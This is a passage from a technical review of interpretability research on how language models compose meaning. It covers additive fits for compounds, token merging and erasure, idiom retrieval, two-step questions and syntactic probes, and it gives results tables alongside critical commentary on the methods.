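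They compared several functions, including simple addition and ridge regression. Ridge regression predicts each component of the compound's vector from all the components of both word vectors, with a penalty on large weights. Averaged over the three newer models, the cosine between the predicted and actual vectors was 0.772 for addition and 0.868 for ridge regression.

BERT scored even higher, with 0.891 for addition. To judge how meaningful this score was, Nagar and colleagues measured the cosines between 1,000 random pairs of compounds, such as "bookstore" and "seashell". They calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between these cosines and those of the predictions, which is 0 if the two sets of cosines have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

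| Model | Cosine, addition | Divergence from random pairs, addition | Cosine, ridge regression | Divergence from random pairs, ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.852 | 0.824 | 0.922 | 0.829 |
| Mistral | 0.854 | 0.829 | 0.914 | 0.831 |
| OpenAI Large | 0.609 | 0.819 | 0.767 | 0.830 |
| BERT | 0.891 | 0.289 | 0.932 | 0.501 |

BERT has the highest cosines and by far the lowest divergences. Its additive predictions are close to the right vectors, but random compounds are often almost as close to each other. OpenAI's model has the lowest cosines, but its predictions are about as easy to distinguish from the random pairs as those of the Google and Mistral models.

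Multiplication failed here too, with average cosines near zero for the newer models and −0.61 for BERT, probably because the components of these vectors can be negative, unlike counts. Two components of −2 and −3 multiply to +6, so the product has the opposite sign from both words' components.

Nagar and colleagues conclude that the newer models are highly compositional. They also tested 10,000 invented compounds such as "zoodough", and adding the word vectors predicted the compounds' vectors about as well as it did for real compounds (for Mistral, 0.862 for invented compounds and 0.854 for real ones). From this they infer that compositionality comes from the models' architecture rather than their training. The result shows that addition can work for compounds absent from the training data. But training could have taught the models a general way of handling new words. Separating the two explanations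 would require a comparison with untrained networks. It's also unclear what the vector for "zoodough" could contain other than "zoo" and "dough", since the word has no established meaning.

The fit reflected human judgments somewhat better than in Liu and Neubig's experiment. People rated how easily one can guess a compound's meaning from its parts, and the additive fit's correlation with these ratings was 0.28 for Google's model, 0.23 for OpenAI's, 0.22 for Mistral's and −0.11 for BERT. The newer models' correlations are positive, as one would expect if the fit measured composition, but even the highest accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the ratings.

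### What a good additive fit leaves open

If a network copied each word's vector unchanged from layer to layer and averaged the copies at the end, adding the word vectors would perfectly predict the direction of its phrase vectors, because a sum and an average point in the same direction. But the network would have done nothing with the phrase except keep the vectors of its individual words and average them.

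Real transformers somewhat resemble this network because each layer adds its result to the existing vector, so part of a word's original embedding can survive to the last layer. A good additive fit may therefore show only that parts of the word embeddings are still present. Nagar and colleagues found that, for simple phrases such as "red ball", the sum of the two word vectors was closer to the phrase vector than either word vector was, but the same would be true in the copying network.

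A moderate fit leaves room for something else. If the cosine between a prediction and the actual vector is 0.772, the prediction accounts for about 60% of the actual vector's squared length. Addition gives "law school" and "school law" the same vector, so any difference between them must come from what addition fails to predict. (A sum can preserve order if the network first changes each word's vector according to its role, a possibility that belongs with roles and fillers.)

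Ridge regression can tell the two orders apart, but its advantage over addition is also hard to interpret. OpenAI's vectors have 3,072 components, so the regression fits about 19 million weights on fewer than 9,000 compounds. Part of its higher score may come from this flexibility.

Its formula also doesn't let one word change what the other contributes, which semanticists consider typical of composition. Ridge regression predicts A**u** + B**v** + **b**, with the same matrices A and B for every phrase. The predicted difference between "fake gun" and "grey gun" is therefore A applied to the difference between the vectors of "fake" and "grey", and it is the same for "fake dog" and "grey dog".

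Nagar and colleagues tried a small neural network that can represent such interactions, and it scored lower than ridge regression on the three newer models. This is weak evidence against interactions, because the network had to pass its input through a layer of only 128 neurons before producing up to 3,072 components.

A better test would use phrases for which semantic theory predicts different kinds of combination. Carvalho and colleagues designed such tests in *Montague semantics and modifier consistency measurement in neural language models*, first released in 2022. If a model's vectors follow the theory, they should behave differently for intersective adjectives, such as "grey", than for adjectives such as "fake". According to a summary by Nagar and colleagues, the models captured some of these properties, but inconsistently, and had particular trouble with non-intersective adjectives.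 This is roughly what one would expect if the vectors mostly preserve the individual words and only partly reflect how one word changes the meaning of another.

### Merging the states of a word or phrase

The studies described so far only compared vectors, which can't show whether the network uses a combined result. In *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) changed the hidden states during a run. At a chosen layer, they replaced the states of all the tokens in a word or phrase with a single vector and let the remaining layers process the shorter sequence. This vector could be the states' average, sum or component-wise maximum, or the last token's state. They reasoned that if the network had already combined the tokens into a stable unit, merging them should do little harm.

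In one task, the model had to name the word that a definition describes, such as completing "a domesticated carnivorous mammal that typically has a long snout… is called a" with "dog". Aljaafari and colleagues used only definitions that the unmodified model had completed correctly, so each percentage point lost is one percent of the answers that model got right. The Llama columns below show results for merging the pieces of split words, such as "nob" and "ler", while the Qwen columns show results for merging whole phrases. They left out the phrase-merging results for Llama3-8B because merging phrases damaged that model so badly.

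| Depth of the merge | Llama3-8B, words, average | Llama3-8B, words, last token | Qwen2.5-3B, phrases, average | Qwen2.5-3B, phrases, last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24.99 | 99.97 | 94.37 | 89.20 |
| 25% | 5.87 | 94.57 | 89.89 | 88.15 |
| 75% | 3.40 | 60.40 | 74.71 | 39.90 |
| 100% | 1.77 | 8.41 | 62.21 | 2.38 |

Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that these models compose meaning across the depth of the network rather than at any particular layer. They suggest that training encourages this because tokenizers split text into pieces that carry largely different information. Merging the pieces early would lose some of that information, so a model does better to keep them separate until later layers.

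But averaging may also produce states that the network never encounters in normal use. Its later layers could then fail even if the merged vector contained everything they needed. Aljaafari and colleagues recognised this problem and ran three controls on fine-tuned models, averaging over the four ways of merging:

- **Length of the vector.** Rescaling the merged vectors to a normal length made little difference in most cases, so their length is probably not the cause.
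- **Random groups.** Merging random groups of tokens did more harm than merging words. At a quarter of the way through Llama3-3B, accuracy was 39.0% for random groups and 68.9% for words.
- **Repeated vectors.** Copying the merged vector into every position of the word, so that the sequence kept its original length, was usually worst of all. At three quarters of the way through Llama3-3B, accuracy fell from 85.1% to 5.4%.

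They take the second control as evidence that the damage reflects linguistic structure rather than unfamiliar states. But random merging mixes unrelated words, so it would lose more information whether or not the states were unfamiliar. The control does show that the pieces of a word belong together more than random tokens do, which if anything counts in favour of word-level composition.

The third control suggests the opposite. The repeated vectors are the same ones that ordinary merging produces, so the extra loss of almost 80 points can't come from missing information about the word. The likely cause is that the later layers can't handle several identical vectors in a row. If an unusual arrangement can do that much damage by itself, the rest of the loss is harder to attribute to a lack of composition.

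Llama3-8B's results for keeping only the last token raise a similar doubt. Merging words shortens its input on this task by only about 10%, yet doing so near the start leaves almost no correct answers. The same operation lowers Qwen2.5-3B's score by only 14.94 points. A failure to combine the pieces of a few split words seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Even if we set aside unfamiliar states, the fall in damage with depth fits gradual composition. Averaging "nob" and "ler" loses information in the first layers, where the network has not yet combined them, and does less damage later, once it has. Aljaafari and colleagues object that the damage doesn't fall steadily. Gemma-2B lost 16.20 points from averaging words at 25% depth and 31.03 at 75%. This is evidence against gradual composition in Gemma-2B, but Llama3-8B's average losses fall at each successive depth in the table.

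The damage should also fall for a reason unrelated to composition. A transformer predicts the next token from the state at the final position, and by the last layer it has little information left to collect from earlier positions. Merging words at that layer would therefore do little harm even if the network had never combined them. This probably also explains the last row for Qwen. Averaging a phrase that includes the final position changes the state from which the model predicts and lowers the score by 62.21 points, while keeping the last token leaves that state unchanged and lowers the score by 2.38.

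The test's starting assumption also has a problem. In a semantic derivation, once "every dog" has a denotation, the later steps no longer need "every" or "dog". But keeping the words can help a language model, because later text may repeat them or depend on their exact form. The model could form a combined meaning at one position and still need the separate words at others. Merging them would then do damage even though the phrase had a meaning of its own.

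Transplanting a state from another run would avoid the averaging, because the network would at least have produced the state itself. One could replace the state at the last word of a phrase in one definition with the corresponding state from another definition, and stop later positions from attending to the rest of the original phrase. If the model then output the word that fits the definition with the new phrase substituted, the transplanted state would have carried the new phrase's meaning.

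## Stored units and computed combinations

If a language model has a single vector for "nobler" or "kick the bucket", it may have computed that vector from the parts, as a semanticist derives the denotation of "every dog", or retrieved something it learned for that sequence of tokens. Retrieval gives a lexical representation, which identifies a unit without encoding how its parts combine.

Both procedures are functions, but they differ in how the value of one expression depends on the values of others. If the model retrieves an entry *e*("kick the bucket"), training could change that entry without changing the values of "kick", "bucket" or "kick the door". If the model instead computes *G*(*m*("kick"), *m*("the bucket")), with the same *G* for every verb and object, any change in *m*("kick") can also affect "kick the door", and the model gets a result even for verb phrases it has never seen.

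For some expressions, the two procedures predict different meanings:

| Expression | Retrieved from an entry | Computed from the parts |
|---|---|---|
| kick the bucket | to die | to strike a pail with one's foot |
| boot the bucket | no entry | to strike a pail with one's foot |
| turncoat | a traitor | some kind of coat |
| zoodough | no entry | something to do with a zoo and dough |

A phrase like "grey cat" is less useful as a test, because a stored entry would presumably give the same meaning as the computation.

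A language model can store some phrases whole and still fit compositional semantics, since a linguist can list idioms alongside single words. A conflict would arise if the model also stored most of what a derivation computes.

### From word pieces to words

Words that the tokenizer splits are a good place to look for retrieval, because their pieces often have no relevant meaning to combine. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "patrolling", which is split into "pat" and "rolling", and the word's meaning can't be worked out from those two pieces.

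In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) first tested whether Llama-2-7B distinguishes words split into several tokens from similar nonwords. They took 10,000 words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens, while keeping typical endings such as "ing" at the end. A classifier that compared each hidden state with its nearest neighbours separated words from nonwords with up to 89% accuracy at the last token. Accuracy reached only 61% at the second-to-last token of longer words, so the signal depends on the word being complete.

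Kaplan and colleagues adapted the logit lens, which the LessWrong user nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, to find out which word a hidden state represents. The logit lens takes a state from the middle of the network and treats it as if it came from the last layer, multiplying it by the unembedding matrix that normally produces the model's final scores. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens suggest what the state represents. The method needs no training, but it works only if the middle layers use roughly the same format as the last one. Kaplan and colleagues replaced the unembedding matrix with the input embeddings because they were looking for the current word, not the next one.

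They then split words that are normally a single token (for example, "cats" into "ca" and "ts"). In the middle layers, the state at the last piece was closest to the embedding of the whole word more than 80% of the time. When they introduced typos instead, the state matched the correctly spelled word about 40% of the time.

Most longer or rarer words have no embedding of their own to compare their states with. For these words, Kaplan and colleagues took the state at the last piece and substituted it for the word in a new prompt that told the model to repeat that word. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote the right word 64% of the time. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's state worked, and Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model may have no entry for them. Successful repetition doesn't establish that the model has an entry, because a state that merely preserved the pieces in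 order would also let the model spell the word.

Their experiments on individual components are more informative. In words of two tokens, the second token attends strongly to the first in the first two or three layers, and then this attention falls by up to about 90%. Feed-forward steps begin to add vectors that resemble the whole word a few layers before the hidden state itself resembles it. Removing these vectors from words such as "eat" plus "ing" reduced the share of hidden states that matched the whole word from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of other feed-forward vectors had little effect.

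Part of that drop was inevitable, because they removed vectors that pointed toward the word and then measured how close the state was to it. A second test avoided this problem. They split country names in two and asked the model for the capitals, which it gave correctly 88% of the time. Removing random feed-forward vectors lowered this to 74%, and removing those that matched the country's name lowered it to 41%. The model evidently uses the whole-word vector to recall facts about the country.

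The vectors also work as input. Kaplan and colleagues converted them into the format of ordinary embeddings and added them to the vocabulary, with some training of the conversion but not of the model. On Wikipedia text, Llama-2-7B predicted the next token correctly 51.9% of the time with the enlarged vocabulary and 52.2% without it. When the researchers used the average of the pieces' embeddings instead, accuracy was 47.3%. So the model's own vector for a word replaces the pieces better than their average does, as one would expect if the model retrieves the word. This may be one reason why the merging experiments of Aljaafari and colleagues, which often averaged states, did so much damage.

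### Token erasure

If a model has replaced several tokens with a single unit, it may no longer need the individual tokens at that position. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden states of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B to identify the current token and its neighbours. The probes' accuracy fell sharply in the early layers at the last token of a name such as "Star Wars" or of a word split into several tokens, but not at other tokens.

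They call this effect erasure. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the state still identifies the whole prompt, so the information has disappeared only in a form that a linear probe can read. Erasure alone also doesn't distinguish retrieval from computation, because the denotation of "every dog", which is computed, doesn't contain the words "every" and "dog" either. The evidence for retrieval is that the effect appeared at the ends of words and names but not, on average, at other tokens, which must have included the ends of many ordinary phrases.

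Feucht and colleagues turned the effect into a score for any sequence of tokens. The score measures how much the probes' probability for the correct tokens drops between layer 1 and layer 9. Drops for tokens inside the sequence raise the score, and drops for tokens outside the sequence lower it. In a passage about the jazz pianist Thelonious Monk, the highest-scoring multi-token sequences were "dramatic" and "twists".

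The method found about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7B in 500 Wikipedia articles, and 44.9% of them were split words or names. It missed more than 98% of the split words in the articles, so its results can't serve as a list of what the model has stored. For Llama-3-8B, whose tokenizer splits fewer words, only 5% of the sequences were split words or names. The others included "gold medalists" and "thank you for your understanding", which mean what their words suggest. If the model does treat these phrases as units, it stores some phrases because they are frequent, whether or not it could compute their meanings.

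### Copying words and copying meanings

Erasure shows what probes can read, but *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence that models use whole words as units. The paper examines induction heads, the attention heads a model uses to repeat earlier text. A head that copies one token at a time should promote only the next token, while one that copies a whole word should also promote the tokens after that.

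To tell them apart, the researchers put a word such as "waxwing" (split into "w", "ax" and "wing") after a series of random tokens, then repeated the random tokens. They transplanted one head's output at the last random token into a run with the first part of the text replaced. Some heads, mostly in the early-middle layers, raised the probability of "ax", although that token was still two steps away. These heads tended to attend to the last piece of the word they were copying, which is where Kaplan and colleagues found the merged vector.

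In Llama-2-7B, switching off the heads that copy whole words made the model worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense tokens. Switching off the heads that copy single tokens made it worse at copying nonsense tokens but spared the other tasks. The model could still copy a list of English words in either case, presumably because either set of heads can do it. Two of the other three models behaved similarly, while the results for Pythia-6.9B were less clear.

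With 32 of the token-copying heads switched off, Llama-2-7B paraphrased sentences it should have copied. For example, "my comments to his lines" became "my comments on his lines", and the phrase about a poet's "fiery orb" moved earlier in the sentence. The paraphrase preserved who had borrowed what from whom, so some information about how the words were combined survived. The experiment doesn't show which heads carried that information or in what form.

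### Idioms and compounds

An idiom such as "kick the bucket" should need its own entry. Two studies from 2025 traced how models find the idiomatic meaning.

Gomes (2025), in *Anatomy of an Idiom*, compared sentences such as "That was a piece of cake" with "That was easy" in Gemma 2-2B. By layer 4, the cosine similarity between the final states of the two was about 0.6. For variants such as "That was a slice of cake", the similarity stayed below about 0.45. A slice of cake is nearly the same as a piece of cake, so a function of the word meanings should have produced more similar results for the two cake sentences.

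Gomes then replaced parts of the computation on the idiom with the corresponding parts from the variant, to find which ones the similarity depended on. Information moved between the words of the idiom mainly in layers 0 to 2, and nearly all of it went to the last word. One attention head in layer 2 contributed to six of the eight idioms tested, but these idioms didn't share a signal that marked them as idioms. The head's query at "bucket" matched the key at "kicked" with a score of 72, but its query at "music" matched the same key with a score of 8, even though "faced the music" is also an idiom. Replacing "kicked" with "booted" or "punched" lowered the score for "bucket" to 28 on average.

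A lookup table inside a transformer should look roughly like this, with components shared by all entries and a separate pairing for each. But the study covers only eight idioms in one small model, and it deliberately leaves out the feed-forward steps, which may be largely responsible for replacing the literal meaning with the figurative one.

*Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang et al., 2025) measured how 245 idioms that could also be taken literally affected the model's output. After "He would kick the bucket because he was so", words like "old" and "sick" fit the figurative reading, while "angry" and "mad" fit the literal one. For each idiom, the researchers added up the probabilities of 20 continuations of each kind. In Llama 3.2 1B, replacing layer 1's attention output at the idiom's tokens with an average value lowered the total probability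 of the figurative continuations by 0.30 and raised that of the literal ones by 0.16. After layer 4, such replacements had almost no effect.

They also copied the outputs of early feed-forward steps and 20 attention heads from the idiom into a literal paraphrase, "He would kick the container because he was so". The figurative total rose by 0.17 and the literal total fell by 0.29, while copying the outputs of random components changed either total by less than 0.01. The outputs of these early steps and heads therefore add the idiomatic meaning to a sentence whose words don't supply it.

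But the model also keeps the literal reading. Oh and colleagues found that the figurative reading mostly reaches the end of the sentence through the state at "because", while information that supports the literal reading gets there more directly from the idiom's tokens. Even when an earlier sentence made clear that someone was kicking a real container, the early layers still retrieved some of the figurative meaning, and later layers adjusted the interpretation to fit the context. Retrieval and literal processing seem to happen in parallel.

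This result doesn't show that the literal route computes a meaning for the whole verb phrase. "Angry" is a likely continuation after "kick" whatever the object is, so information about the verb alone might produce it. A better test would use continuations that depend on the combination of verb and object.

There is much less evidence about opaque compounds. Dhar and colleagues compared "turncoat" with "trenchcoat" to test whether a model treats a traitor as a kind of coat, but a model that passes could have stored both words. New compounds are a better test of computation because the model has no stored entry for them. Nagar and colleagues found an additive fit for "zoodough", but this gives little evidence about whether the model computed a relation between the two words. One could check whether swapping "dough" for "cake" inside the model changes what it infers about a compound it has never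 seen.

### Words the model doesn't write

A model could also compute on stored units. In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which it summarized in *A global workspace in language models* (2026). The paper looks for concepts that a model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, is in a position to mention, whether or not it is about to.

Its method, the Jacobian lens, refines the logit lens. A small change to a hidden state at layer ℓ changes the final states at that position and at later ones. The researchers calculated these effects, averaged them over 1,000 prompts, and obtained a matrix J_ℓ that translates the format of layer ℓ into that of the last layer. The readout for a hidden state *h* is

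lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)),

where W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm rescales the vector. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ changes nothing. The two methods agree in the last layers, but the Jacobian lens gives meaningful words at earlier layers where the logit lens doesn't.

Each direction the lens uses corresponds to one token in the vocabulary. The paper defines the "J-space" as all vectors formed by adding a small number of these directions, typically at most 25, with positive weights. At a single position and layer, the contents of the J-space are therefore a weighted list of words, which partly answers whether the representations are separate items or structured combinations. A list containing "dog", "bites" and "man" would be the same whether the dog or the man did the biting, unless the weights encoded the difference. The paper mentions extensions to words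 and phrases of several tokens, but giving a phrase its own direction would not by itself show how its parts combine.

Items on this list affect what the model says. The researchers asked Claude to think of a sport, and "Soccer" appeared in the readout just before it answered. When they swapped the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" direction, Claude answered "Rugby". They also split the vectors for various concepts into two parts, one inside the J-space and one outside it. The part inside made up only 6–7% of a vector's variance, but swapping it put the new concept among the five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the part outside.

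The order of the items can also suggest a structured computation. In one example, the model had to copy a sentence about a painting while computing 3² − 2 without writing out the calculation. At one token of the copied sentence, the readout contained "arithmetic" in the earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". Nine is the value of 3², a constituent of the expression, so a word-like item appears where a derivation would have an intermediate result. One would expect this order if the model used nine to get seven, but it doesn't prove that the model did.

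Models probably compose most sentence meanings outside the J-space. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that models still produce fluent text and parse their input when the J-space is suppressed, and that suppression mainly impairs more complex internal reasoning. If so, the lack of grammatical structure in a list of active words is little evidence about how the model represents who did what in an ordinary sentence.

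### Questions with two steps

Semantic derivations often apply one function to the result of another. In "the birth year of the director of *Cape Fear*", the inner phrase denotes Martin Scorsese, and the outer function maps him to 1942. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) tests whether models compute such intermediate results.

They used 18 tasks of the form *g*(*f*(*x*)). Some combine two facts, such as a film's director and the director's birth year, or a landmark's country and that country's capital. Others require finding the opposite of an English word and translating it into Spanish, German or French, or adding 10 to a number and doubling the result. Each prompt contained ten examples of inputs and final answers, followed by a new input, so the model had to infer which function to apply from the examples, without a phrase like the one about *Cape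 Fear*.

The researchers first measured the compositionality gap, a term that Press and colleagues introduced in 2022. It is the share of cases in which a model gets the combined question wrong, out of those in which it gets each step right separately. For Llama 3 3B, the gap ranged from 20% to 100% depending on the task. They then compared more models on four of the tasks, with 100 examples of each:

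| Comparison | Gap, first model | Gap, second model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B and 405B parameters | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1B and 32B parameters | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

Larger models did better, although the gap didn't shrink between the 70B and 405B versions of Llama 3. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. A model that first writes "Martin Scorsese" has split a two-step question into two one-step questions, so the 18% for o4-mini doesn't measure what it can do within its hidden states. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

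When Khandelwal and Pavlick added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2" to the prompts, the gap shrank faster as models grew, and Llama 3 70B came much closer to closing it. Some of the original failures must therefore have occurred because the models didn't recognise the task.

Next they applied the logit lens to questions that Llama 3 3B had answered correctly, which left 12 tasks with at least ten usable examples. At each layer, they looked for the input, the intermediate result and the answer among the highest-ranked tokens. They scored each by its reciprocal rank, which is 1 for the top token, 1/2 for the second, and so on.

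When the task was to find an antonym and translate it into Spanish, the English antonym was clearly visible before the Spanish word. For "bogus", the expected sequence is "authentic" and then "auténtico". When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, there was no sign of the director. Tasks with the same arithmetic structure could also differ, depending on whether the model had to add 10 or 100. Overall, 82% of examples had either a strong signal for an intermediate result (a reciprocal rank of at least 0.5) or almost none (below 0.1).

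Khandelwal and Pavlick call the two patterns compositional and direct processing. Direct processing, which they also call idiomatic, resembles retrieving an idiom. The strength of the intermediate signal explained only 22% of the variation in accuracy between tasks, so the two patterns were about equally compatible with correct answers.

The geometry of the embeddings predicted the pattern much better. For each task, the researchers looked for a single vector that, when added to the input's embedding, gives the answer's output vector. They fitted it on 100 examples and tested it on the rest. The better this worked, the weaker the signal for the intermediate result, with r² = 0.65 across the tasks and an average of 0.66 over the five models they tested. They suggest that a model computes a function directly if pretraining has given it a simple representation of the whole function, and otherwise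 computes it step by step.

This hypothesis is attractive, but the film task may fit it only because the task's answers vary so little. The analysis uses only the first token of each answer, and Llama 3's tokenizer splits a year such as 1942 into "194" and "2". Nearly all the answers therefore begin with one of a few similar tokens, and adding a single vector can get close to all of them. It would help to know whether the correlation holds among tasks with equally varied answers.

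### Is an undetected intermediate result absent?

The director's absence from the logit lens output could mean that the model never represents the director, or that the lens can't detect the representation. The second possibility is plausible for several reasons.

An antonym like "authentic" is often a single token, but "Martin Scorsese" is more than one, so the logit lens can be used to look only for the first token, "Martin". The work on erasure suggests that models replace the tokens of a name with a vector for the whole name, and this vector may not point toward "Martin". The logit lens is therefore likely to miss the kind of intermediate result that the film task requires.

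The split year is also a problem because a model needs only the director's approximate birth year to predict "194", and it might get that from the period of the film. It may need the director's identity only to choose the last digit, which it does in a later step that the analysis didn't cover.

A property can also affect a model's output without appearing as a word in any readout. In an example from the Anthropic paper, "adjective" appeared in the Jacobian lens when Claude was asked which part of speech would come next in a passage. It didn't appear when Claude continued the passage with an adjective, as the grammar required, though Claude used the category both times.

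Because a readout isn't enough, Khandelwal and Pavlick made two further checks. They first tried a different decoding method, which uses the model's own later layers to decode the state, and found broadly similar patterns, though the correlation with geometry fell to 0.30. They also swapped hidden states between tasks that share their first step. For example, a model translating the opposite of "bogus" into Spanish might receive a state from a run that translates the opposite of "philosophical" into German. If that state represents just the antonym "practical", the model should now answer "práctico".

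On average, the score for the original answer fell by 0.95 and the score for the Spanish translation of the new antonym rose by 0.20. This supports the claim that the model uses the antonym. But the score for the German answer rose by 0.24, so the transplanted state also contained information about the other task's language or its final answer. The effects were smaller for tasks about companies. No other task shares the film task's first step, so the researchers couldn't test the film task this way.

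A more powerful decoder wouldn't settle the question, because it could learn to name the directors itself. We need a test in which the two hypotheses predict different answers, and we can get one from the definitions at the start of this section. Suppose we edit a model so that it gives Scorsese's birth year as 1952. If the model answers the film question by first identifying the director, its answer should change for every film he directed. If it has stored a separate link from each film to a year, its answers should stay the same. The edit would have to change only the model's information about Scorsese himself, which is difficult with current methods. If it did, unchanged answers would be evidence that the intermediate step is missing, and not just hard to detect.

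## Syntactic structure inside the network

A semantic derivation follows a syntax tree. In "The dog that chased the cat barked", "the cat" comes right before "barked", but "barked" applies to the dog because "the cat" belongs to the relative clause. If a network computes the meanings of phrases from the meanings of their parts, it needs some way to determine which parts combine. It might hold a whole tree in its hidden states, or only as much structure as each prediction requires.

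### Trees as distances between words

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for whole trees. In the trees they used, every word except the main verb attaches to the word it depends on. In "every old dog barks", "every" and "old" attach to "dog", and "dog" attaches to "barks". The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them:

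| | every | old | dog | barks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| old | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| barks | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

"Every" and "old" are neighbours in the sentence but two links apart in the tree.

The structural probe is a matrix *B*, the same for all sentences, that maps each word's hidden state *h* to a new vector. Training adjusts *B* so that the squared distance between two of the new vectors approximates the distance in the tree:

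d(i, j)² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ (B(hᵢ − hⱼ)) ≈ number of links between words i and j.

The distances must be squared to match the table exactly. Suppose *B* puts "barks" at (0, 0, 0), "dog" at (1, 0, 0), "every" at (1, 1, 0) and "old" at (1, 0, 1). The squared distances then match because each link has its own direction at right angles to the others. Ordinary distances could not match in any number of dimensions. "Every" and "old" would each have to be 1 away from "dog" and 2 away from each other, so "dog" would be exactly halfway between them. "Dog" would also have to be halfway between "every" and "barks", which would put "old" and "barks" at the same point.

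The squared lengths of these four vectors are 0, 1, 2 and 2, which are the words' depths in the tree, counted from the main verb. Hewitt and Manning trained a separate map for depth. They found suitable maps for ELMo and BERT but not for the baselines. Linking each word to its nearest neighbour then gives an approximate tree, as the accompanying post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* illustrates.

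A semantic derivation needs more information than distances provide. In both "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", each noun is one link from the verb, so the two sentences have the same distances. In *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a "polar probe" that also uses the direction from one word's vector to another's. If subjects always lie in one direction from their verbs and objects in another, the direction identifies the relation. The polar probe recovered both the type of a relation and which word depends on which, and it performed nearly twice as well as the structural probe. It worked in the middle layers of many models and was more precise in the newest models of the time.

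But a probe might link "dog" and "barks" simply because dogs bark. To test this, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, trained two probes on ordinary sentences, using BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. They then tested the probes on grammatical nonsense in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", where word meanings are no help. Both probes did worse on the nonsense with every model. For one probe, the share of correct links fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points.

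Ordinary scores therefore overstate how much syntax these probes find. It is less certain by how much, because the models may analyse nonsense less well than ordinary text. Even a probe that isolated syntax perfectly could not show that a model uses it.

An early study of whether models use syntactic structure found mixed evidence. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) measured how individual neurons contribute to a model's choice of verb form. The models relied on similar neurons in sentences with similar structures. But although a textbook would state a single rule for agreement, the models had two distinct mechanisms for it, depending on the structure of the sentence.

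### Questions, clefts and other displaced phrases

In "I know what she saw", "what" is the object of "saw" but appears before the subject, "she". Linguists call this a filler-gap dependency, where the displaced phrase is the filler and the empty position after the verb is the gap. Such sentences are a good test because "saw" needs an object, and the network has to keep track of one that appeared earlier. Many theories hold that questions, relative clauses and several other constructions displace phrases in the same way.

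In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) tested whether models also treat filler-gap constructions alike. They used seven, each with a matching sentence that has no gap. The last column shows how often each construction occurs in a collection of 16,622 English sentences from the web.

| Construction | With a gap | Without a gap | Count |
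|---|---|---|---|
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked **was** | The boy and the man liked **him** | 504 |
| Question after "know" | I know who the man liked **.** | I know that the man liked **him** | 308 (with "wonder") |
| Question after "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked **.** | I wonder if the man liked **him** | 308 (with "know") |
| Main question | Who did the man like **?** | Did the man like **him** | 82 |
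| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked **.** | It was clear that the man liked **the boy** | 20 |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked **was** | That the man liked **it** | 6 |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked **.** | Actually, the man liked **the boy** | 6 |

The method was distributed alignment search in its simplest form, which looks for a single direction in the hidden states. If **b** is the state in the base sentence, **s** the state in the source sentence and **a** the direction, with length 1, the intervention is

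**b** + (**s**·**a** − **b**·**a**)**a**.

It replaces the base state's value along **a** with the source state's value and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. The researchers trained the direction on six constructions and tested it on the seventh, in Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. If all seven share a mechanism, replacing the value along a direction learned from questions and relative clauses should also change whether the model predicts a gap in a cleft.

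They scored each intervention by how much it changed the odds between the two continuations, using a natural log scale. For example, if "him" is 20 times as likely as a full stop before the intervention, and the full stop is 20 times as likely as "him" afterwards, the odds have changed by a factor of 400 and the score is the natural log of 400, or about 6.

Transfer succeeded. In sentences with one clause, the shifts in held-out constructions were significantly larger than in two control tasks at every position. One control tested subject-verb agreement. The other used verbs with and without objects, so the model chose between similar continuations but no phrase had moved. For the smallest model, a regression estimates a typical score at the verb of about 9.3 for constructions in the training set and 8.8 for held-out ones, a difference that is not significant.

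The type of displaced phrase made more difference. The typical score at the verb was 11.2 when the sentences that supplied the direction and the test sentences were both about people ("who") or both about things ("what"), and 6.9 when they didn't match. Standard accounts of displacement don't distinguish between people and things. But switching between them also meant changing "who" to "what" and "him" to "it", so some of the drop may come from those words.

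Transfer also varied between constructions. When Boguraev and colleagues trained directions on one construction at a time, rare constructions, notably pseudo-clefts, tended to benefit most from directions trained on others. Topicalization is equally rare but benefited little, and relative clauses, although the most common, were of little help to other constructions. The researchers propose that the model develops separate mechanisms for frequent constructions and reuses them for rarer constructions that are similar. They explain the two exceptions by their differences from the other constructions, since topicalization lacks a question word and relative clauses modify a noun. This account is plausible, but they explained the exceptions after seeing the results, and there are only six frequency counts.

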